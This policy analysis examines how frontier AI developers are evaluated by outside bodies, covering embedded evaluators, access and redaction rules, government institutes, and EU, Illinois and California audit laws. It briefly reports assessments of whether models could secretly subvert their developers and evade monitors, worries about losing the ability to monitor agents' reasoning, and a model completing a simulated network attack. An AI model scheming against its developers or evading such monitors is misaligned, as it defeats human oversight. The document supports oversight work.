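The same update announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. METR uses its own money and has no comparable business with Anthropic. SecureBio is also evaluating the company's models, and Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators makes bias easier to spot if they examine some of the same questions and publish their answers. Anthropic says that METR will publish its risk assessment results. It has been less specific about Accenture. It says that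 embedded evaluators can report incidents and inform the public, but that there are no standards for how they should do so.

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The November review covered Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this review made some people in the field worry about how soon AI could build more powerful successors on its own. The reviews show that METR can still publish findings that cause concern about a company that has given it deep access. But METR had also reviewed earlier reports under narrower arrangements, so it is unclear from these reviews alone how much employee-like access has added.

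### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. OpenAI calls the agreements the first phase of its programme and says they also support its commitments under the White House accord that developers signed in September. Each organisation has a different task and different access.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
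| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
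| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Pre-approved models, safety documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems |

Apollo's assignment illustrates how claims and access fit together. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in detail:

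- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo needs training records to test the first claim and logs of internal use to test the third. It could partly test the second with access to the models alone. If its six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days in total, while the Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 on site. But OpenAI can withhold material that it considers a trade secret, a security risk or technically infeasible to provide. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team.

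METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. In October, METR proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed assessment is less extensive than METR proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

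Goodfire's arrangement is closest to contracted evaluation, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. The September letter on independence would bar developers from owning evaluators.

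METR accepts no payment from AI companies. Press accounts do not say whether OpenAI pays the other three assessors, but OpenAI provides Apollo with the computing power and tools for its tests. The accounts also mention no cooling-off period before an assessor's staff can join OpenAI, and no outside body to settle disputes over access or redactions. If the agreements don't provide for such a body, an assessor whose request OpenAI refuses can do little except complain publicly or leave.

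None of this work had been running for long by the end of November. Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027 if they began when it signed.

### What counts as employee-like access?

Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators on 12 September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must inform OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches it.

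OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's announcement also lists source code, training data and discussions with engineers among the resources assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation.

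"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because companies keep secrets from many of their own staff. A developer may let only a few people handle its model weights, for example, so denying an evaluator access to the weights could be consistent with Altman's promise. The limits on conversation are harder to defend on these grounds, because most employees can ask a colleague a question without the company approving that colleague first.

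The rule about employees who come forward may matter more than the list of approved interviewees. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An evaluator that interviewed 30 employees at random would have about a 26% chance of meeting at least one of them. If each of the 10 had a 20% chance of approaching the evaluator in private, the chance that at least one would do so is 89%. If involving the company cut each person's chance to 2%, the chance of hearing from any of them would fall to 18%.

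Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to invite these organisations in, and he thinks all four are good choices. He also thinks it plainly fails to meet Altman's promise, and hopes OpenAI will treat it as a step towards fuller access. His judgement of the published terms seems fair. Anthropic has published a broad promise and fewer detailed restrictions, which is too little to show that its evaluators have much better access. A fair comparison will have to wait until METR, which works with both companies, reports what each refused to show it.

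### Employees who talk to evaluators

Access to staff is of little use to evaluators if the staff are afraid to speak. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the previous week, wrote an open letter to the company's safety leadership. They warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking, and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

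Two of them linked their dismissal directly to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason for his dismissal was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies.

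OpenAI gives a different account in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. It said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It generally keeps employment matters private and declined to debate the details.

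The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator could disclose more than the company's rules allow, and a company could use a minor breach as an excuse to remove a critic. Either way, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say as little as possible. Written rules about what staff may share with approved evaluators would protect those who follow them and make leaks easier to prove.

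Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than six weeks later, but METR got less access than it had proposed.

### Permission to publish

Deep access does little for the public if the evaluator can't report what it finds. After the summer pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information and, unlike in some previous evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. CNA reports that they expect more transparency in future.

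Published reports are much more informative when evaluators have the right to disclose redactions. Suppose that 20 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and that developers remove all mention of it from 10 of those reports. Readers would see 90 reassuring reports, 10 of which (11%) would be hiding a serious problem. Now suppose that evaluators must mark every redaction, and that developers also remove harmless trade secrets from 20 of the 80 reports that found no serious problem. Readers would see 60 reassuring reports with no redactions, all accurate, and 30 marked reports, a third of which would be hiding a serious problem. They would know which reports to question, even though developers had hidden the same number of problems.

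Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on the remaining questions, and will list anything it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

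The rules are stricter for anything that Apollo learns from employees. It can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings. This protects readers from rumours and misunderstandings, but gives OpenAI considerable control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories. OpenAI may be particularly reluctant to make formal statements now, because California could use them against it in a lawsuit. ITPro reports that the state sued the company in November, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

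When an evaluator publishes a conclusion but not the private evidence for it, readers have to trust the evaluator. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. The practice lets the public learn something from evidence that a developer would never publish. An evaluator can avoid it by using only public evidence, as several groups that rate AI companies' safety practices do, but then it must decide how to treat companies that disclose little.

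If evaluators give their best estimate of the risk when a company withholds information, a company with a bad secret gets a better rating by hiding it. If they assume the worst, their ratings may be unfair, and the company can dismiss them as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a low score for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

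Developers may also share less with an evaluator whose reports make it easy to rank them against their rivals. METR deliberately made comparisons very difficult in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which draws on several companies' private information. A government that wants to know the overall level of risk may accept this in return for better evidence. But it makes the report less useful to customers, investors and regulators who want to pressure the worst company.

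### Evaluators also need privacy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the debate over access has neglected evaluators' own secrets. They describe the conflict using four sets of information. P_M is what the developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the developer. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the developer needs to know about the evaluation. There is a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

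P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Here ∩ means the items that two sets have in common, and ≠ ∅ means that there is at least one.

Test questions are the clearest example of what evaluators need to hide. When an evaluator sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could record and train on them, a worry that also arose over FrontierMath. Partly for this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back a fully private set. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also contain information that a government doesn't want to share with a company. Evaluators may need to hide their scoring rules too, so that developers can't tailor a model to them.

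Embedded evaluation can make this problem worse. An evaluator that uses the developer's devices in the developer's building may reveal which logs it opens and which failures it suspects. The company could then correct only the failure the evaluator is looking for, or prepare an explanation for it. In the Gujarat experiment, the backchecks were useful partly because auditors didn't know when to expect them. An evaluator that must ask permission for each interview or document loses much of that advantage.

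Developers can reply that complete privacy for evaluators would be dangerous. An unmonitored evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards, or fail to protect it from theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. AI companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to their rivals.

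Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptography and secure hardware as possible solutions. In principle, a system using them could run an evaluator's test on a developer's model and release only the result, so that neither side saw the other's secrets. A simpler safeguard would let a developer's security staff record an evaluator's activity but forbid them to share those records with the teams under evaluation unless they suspected misuse. These methods suit question sets and automated tests, but they would protect interviews much less, because a company can often find out which of its staff have met an evaluator.

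## What government institutes and audit laws provide so far

Private evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, but a government can legally require cooperation. The European Union can demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses, while the British and American institutes still test models by agreement with the developers. Illinois law requires outside audits from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor.

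### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of initial funding and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. That could pay for more than 40 trials like Active Site's every year if the institute did nothing else. Britain has shown that a government can fund this research, but the institute's annual budget is not much more than the $71 million that donors committed to METR in six months.

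Hiring is harder because UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what frontier developers pay experienced researchers. It has still recruited senior people from the industry. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Public funding therefore doesn't remove the personal ties that worry METR's critics, and Leung's advisory role adds a direct link to the government in power.

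Much of what UK AISI produces is a public good. Its evaluation software, Inspect, is free for developers, nonprofits and other governments to use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined results from more than 30 models and drew on the institute's own studies of whether AI helps novices with biology. UK AISI also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant programme launched in July 2025 with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. A public institute has therefore accepted help from a developer, although this help was for research grants rather than tests of the developer's models.

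UK AISI's 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a public tester can add. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

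Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview also advertised the model's abilities. UK AISI, which had no model to sell, broadly confirmed Anthropic's account with a test that Anthropic hadn't designed, and explained the test's limits. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. An institute that tests rival companies' models can give them the same tasks and publish the comparison, which METR avoided doing in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

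UK AISI can also work with the intelligence and defence agencies, which have information about weapons and cyberattacks that they can't share with a private evaluator. This makes its tests more realistic in the areas where mistakes could be most serious, but outsiders can't check results that the government keeps secret. They also can't check results that a private evaluator keeps secret under a confidentiality agreement.

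The institute's main weakness is that it has no legal right to test models. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute pre-release access to any model. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in 2024 that he would make the companies' promises legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, but it is still part of his old department.

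That matters because ministers can change what the institute studies. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how public services could use its models. The change probably helped research into weapons and cyberattacks, which remained in the institute's remit. But a minister who can remove bias from the remit in a day could remove loss of control just as quickly, and this minister was also seeking business from a company whose models his institute tested. There is no public evidence that the minister's power over the remit or his dealings with Anthropic have altered a finding.

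### The American centre

The US institute, now called CAISI, is smaller than UK AISI and has changed more. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 financial year, about a ninth of UK AISI's annual budget.

CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. This is an advantage for research on nuclear weapons, because a private evaluator can't legally see the information needed to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous.

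Most of those evaluations have not led to a detailed public report. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models, and in September 2025 it published a long evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, and others can check them because anyone can download the models. But the choice of what to publish suited CAISI's parent department, whose job is to promote American business. Even if every report is accurate, a tester that reports mainly on foreign models can give a misleading picture of the industry.

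The centre's mandate creates the same concern. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from its name and told it to concentrate on national security risks. He also told it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. An evaluator with that job has a reason to avoid findings that foreign regulators could use against an American developer.

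Even so, both institutes survived a change of government, kept testing for severe harms, and won agreements with more companies. Their history is stronger evidence that politicians can redirect public testers than that politicians will abolish them. It suggests that a government that wants people to believe its institute's findings should protect the institute's budget and leadership by law and require it to publish the same kinds of results about domestic and foreign models.

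### What European law can compel

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

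Unlike the British and American institutes, the Commission can use these powers to choose an evaluator, pay it from public money and make the developer give it access to the model. But the powers are for investigations, and the Act doesn't require the AI Office to test every model before release. The powers were only a few months old by the end of 2026, so there is little evidence of how firmly the Commission will use them.

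In 2025 the AI Office also invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance, divided into lots on subjects such as biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. METR has a small European contract of this kind. The Commission can get threat models and test methods from several specialist organisations without employing every expert itself, but it still needs staff who can judge the quality of the work.

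Routine outside testing depends on the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties. A developer that signs it promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model as well as its own staff. There are two main exceptions:

- The developer does not need an outside evaluator if the model is similar to one that has already gone through a full assessment and proved acceptably safe.
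- The developer can go ahead without one if it has searched early and in good faith, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

The first exception avoids paying twice for nearly the same knowledge, but the developer initially decides whether two models are similar. The second is hard to avoid in a field with a few dozen organisations, and a shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the rule. A public body that trained more evaluators, or a fund that supported new ones, would make this exception harder to use.

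Under the Code, the developer also appoints the evaluator, which is the arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. In some ways the Code goes further than the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have made with their embedded evaluators. Developers that sign must give suitable outside researchers free access to study a model after its release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and must not sue them for testing it in good faith. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission in some other way that it is complying with the Act.

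### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), the first American law that requires outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the earlier laws in California and New York.

The audit duty covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in an incident such as a weapons attack or a model's escape from control. Each developer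 must also hire an outside auditor every year.

This audit checks whether the developer has met its legal duties. It doesn't require anyone to test the model. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran the biology tests its framework promised, without asking whether better tests would have found a danger. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum role for them, so a developer could describe a very limited one.

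A compliance audit still has some value for research. Before it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. An auditor who can see the unredacted records and must assess the company's internal controls would make it riskier for the company to leave out a test with embarrassing results. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

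The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, which is more than METR or Apollo Research has under its agreement with OpenAI. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can limit the notes it takes. The developer, not the auditor, publishes the report, and can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. The law gives them no general right to the full version, so the officials who enforce the audit requirement may know little more about the findings than the public does.

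The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developers covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. A larger developer would care more about the bad publicity. Only the Attorney General can sue, because legislators amended the bill to rule out private lawsuits. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that concerns from several groups, including Anthropic, were answered by other late changes on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets.

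Illinois also requires large developers to pay into a small pool that covers the state's cost of administering the law, each according to its share. The money doesn't pay for audits, but the arrangement shows that a legislature can charge frontier developers collectively. The state could use the same mechanism to pay auditors if it also took over choosing them.

### Can an auditor be independent of a developer that pays it?

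Illinois's audit provisions forbid a developer to hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party", and they forbid payment that depends on the audit's results. They expressly allow the developer to pay the auditor. In their survey of audit laws, Kalkar and colleagues write that Illinois auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies, but the provisions don't use that phrase.

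The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". The term can't include the audit fee, because the law allows developers to pay their auditors. It most naturally covers shares, loans and similar stakes. The law therefore bans an audit firm that owns shares in a developer and would lose $10,000 by publishing a critical report, as in the earlier example. But it allows a firm that owns no shares and earns $4 million a year from the developer, even though the firm could lose all of that income if the developer hired another auditor the next year.

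It is less clear whether the law would let Accenture audit Anthropic. A court might regard their joint business group as a financial interest or as an ordinary commercial relationship. The law doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling other services to the developer, and it has no rule on rotation or moving between jobs. The report must list any conflicts of interest among the audit team's members, but these conflicts don't disqualify the firm.

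An Illinois auditor can be independent in the limited sense that it owns no part of the developer and earns the same whatever it finds, but not in the stronger sense used in the Gujarat experiment, where the factory neither chose nor paid its auditor. The law permits a fee but doesn't require one, so a nonprofit such as METR could do the audit unpaid. The developer would still decide whether to invite METR back.

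### Voluntary verification in California and Connecticut

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate evaluators rather than developers. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company, but the text doesn't bar financial dependence. The agency is to consider whether an organisation keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment, so one that earned most of its income from a single developer might still qualify.

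No company has to hire one of these organisations. An earlier draft of the law gave developers a strong reason to do so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the matter.

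Dropping the legal shield was probably wise while developers choose their own verifiers. The shield would have made a lenient certificate more valuable and given verifiers a reason to compete on leniency. But dropping it also removed most of the incentive to take part. A developer that pays for an assessment now gains only some evidence in its favour if the report is good, and risks a court hearing about the report if it is bad. Developers that expect to do well will be more willing to volunteer, so the verified companies may not be the ones that most need checking.

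The other Californian law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can carry out the audits it covers, which SB 813 defines as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may therefore fall outside the scheme.

According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law bars auditors from auditing a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This is broader than the Illinois rule and could exclude a firm with a large consulting contract. The law also forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have added a 12-month cooling-off period afterwards. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor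 from the register.

Connecticut's HB 5222, which legislators passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The pilot can show whether companies volunteer and whether verifiers disagree with one another. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether such organisations would be useful, and Ohio's proposal for a voluntary licence was still a bill in October 2026.

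### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Two proposals in Congress would make outside assessment compulsory nationwide. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have the largest developers assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would also provide for assessments twice a year, with CAISI as the main licensing body. It would protect the assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and override some state laws on AI.

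The FRONTIER AI Act's twice-yearly assessments would suit the pace of AI development better than the annual audits in Illinois. They would also be closer to dangerous-capability research, because assessors would verify that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. But licensing alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed firm.

The discussion draft also raises the question of what role CAISI should have. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body which licenses evaluators should not test models itself, because it would be judging organisations that do the same work. CAISI already tests models. It could license evaluators, serve as a public tester or set standards, but one small centre would struggle to do all three well.

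Neither proposal was law when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed them in October 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and needs a new sponsor. If Congress later passes a federal law with audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, developers could comply with the Illinois law by meeting the federal rules.

The federal government's main step so far is an accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could legally abandon its promise, and would be most tempted to do so when an audit was about to go badly. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the accord for endorsing a system in which companies choose and pay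 their evaluators. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to it.

### The AI Safety Fund and how the arrangements compare

The AI Safety Fund is the closest existing thing to a pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, with several philanthropic partners and more than $10 million in initial commitments. It gives grants to independent researchers for work such as developing new ways to evaluate models. The Forum took over managing the fund from the Meridian Institute in 2025.

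That change moved the fund closer to the companies whose products its grants help to study. Applicants know that an industry body decides who gets the money, but the grants usually fund research on a method rather than one company's model, so a particular grant poses little threat to any single developer. The fund is also small. Its initial commitments, spread over several years, were about a ninth of what UK AISI spends in one year. The fund shows that rival developers will share the cost of some public goods, but they have contributed little without a law requiring it.

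| Arrangement | Who finances it | Who does the work | Who selects the evaluator | Is access guaranteed? | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Taxpayers | Mostly its own staff | Government | No, developers must agree | UK AISI, except for sensitive results |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Its own staff and other agencies | Government | No, except for models anyone can download | CAISI, selectively |
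| EU investigation | Taxpayers | AI Office or appointed experts | European Commission | Yes, with large fines for refusal | Commission, subject to confidentiality |
| EU Code of Practice | Left to developer and evaluator | Outside evaluator | Developer | Promised by those that sign, with exceptions | Developer, in summary |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Private auditor | Developer | Yes, to records the auditor reasonably needs | Developer, with redactions |
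| California SB 813 | Company being assessed | Designated private organisation | Company being assessed | No | No rule for individual assessments |
| White House accord | Developer | External auditor | Developer | No | No enforceable duty |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Outside evaluator | Developer | Only by agreement | Evaluator, within agreed limits |
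| AI Safety Fund | Developers and foundations | Grant recipients | Frontier Model Forum | No | Grant recipients |
| Proposed pooled fund | Developers, by law | Qualified private evaluators | Fund administrator | Yes, with binding arbitration of disputes | A public statement on each evaluation |

Only the EU's investigations, which are new, and the proposed fund, which doesn't exist yet, combine guaranteed access with an evaluator that the developer hasn't chosen. The British and American institutes choose their own tests but depend on developers' goodwill to run them. Illinois guarantees access, but to an auditor that the developer picks. Governments could fill either gap by building on these arrangements. Britain could give UK AISI a legal right to test models, and Illinois could assign auditors to developers.

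### When nothing follows from a bad result

Some sceptics think that who pays for evaluation matters less than the fact that a developer can usually release a model whatever the evaluators find. They argue that evaluators help companies look responsible while taking money and attention away from campaigns for binding rules. They also think evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because an AI developer can proceed unless somebody shows that its model is dangerous, whereas a drug company must show that its product is safe. UK AISI itself has said that its tests can't establish that a model is safe.

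In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht raises a related worry about "normalizing inaction", where each alarming result with no consequences makes the next one easier to ignore. If the results show a serious danger now, evaluators should demand that the developer stop, but if they show only where the technology is heading, dramatic publicity is misleading. Either way, when a model with worrying scores is released and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the scores as a false alarm. Leicht would like each set of results to lead to a clear recommendation, anywhere from unrestricted release to no release.

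The example of the developer that may not want to know about a danger helps show what is right in this criticism. In that example, the danger had a 10% chance of existing and would cause harm of 300, a test cost 5, and safeguards cost 20. Suppose the developer has so little to lose that it will ignore even a known danger.

| What the law requires | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
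| A test, with no consequences | 35 |
| Safeguards on every model, with no test | 20 |
| A test, and safeguards if it finds the danger | 7 |

A test that nobody acts on is worse than no test, because it costs 5 and prevents nothing. A law without a test is also expensive, since nine times out of ten it forces the developer to guard against a danger that isn't there, so a legislature might refuse to pass it. The total cost is lowest with both the test and the legal consequence, which supports the reply that evaluators make workable laws possible.

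The example exaggerates the sceptics' case in one respect, because real test results can matter even without a law. Developers have delayed releases and added safeguards after their own tests. Customers and insurers can also react to results, and network operators can prepare for a model that is good at hacking. These responses are least reliable when a rival is about to release something similar.

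Existing laws also depend on a supply of qualified evaluators. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety, and the EU's Code lets developers proceed if they can't find anybody qualified. If the nonprofits and public institutes hadn't trained such people, the Illinois rule would be hard to follow and developers could easily avoid the EU's. This argument is weaker for evaluators who oppose binding rules to protect their access. Leicht points to a different political weakness: some funders support both evaluators and the groups that campaign for compulsory evaluation. Opponents can then present the campaign as a search for customers.

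Leicht also observed, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release. The European Commission can now order a dangerous model off the market, although models don't need its approval before release. In Illinois a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a promise not to release a model above a certain threshold will have some legal force from 2028. But the developer writes the framework and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could weaken a threshold, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

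Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should supply "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide how to act on it. This is compatible with Leicht's wish for clear recommendations if a public authority makes them. Separating the two roles would also protect evaluators, because a developer that disliked a decision would have less reason to blame them. But the authority would need to read the full report, have staff who understood it, and be able to delay a release. The Commission comes closest to meeting these conditions. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive a redacted report and can sue for up to $3 million.
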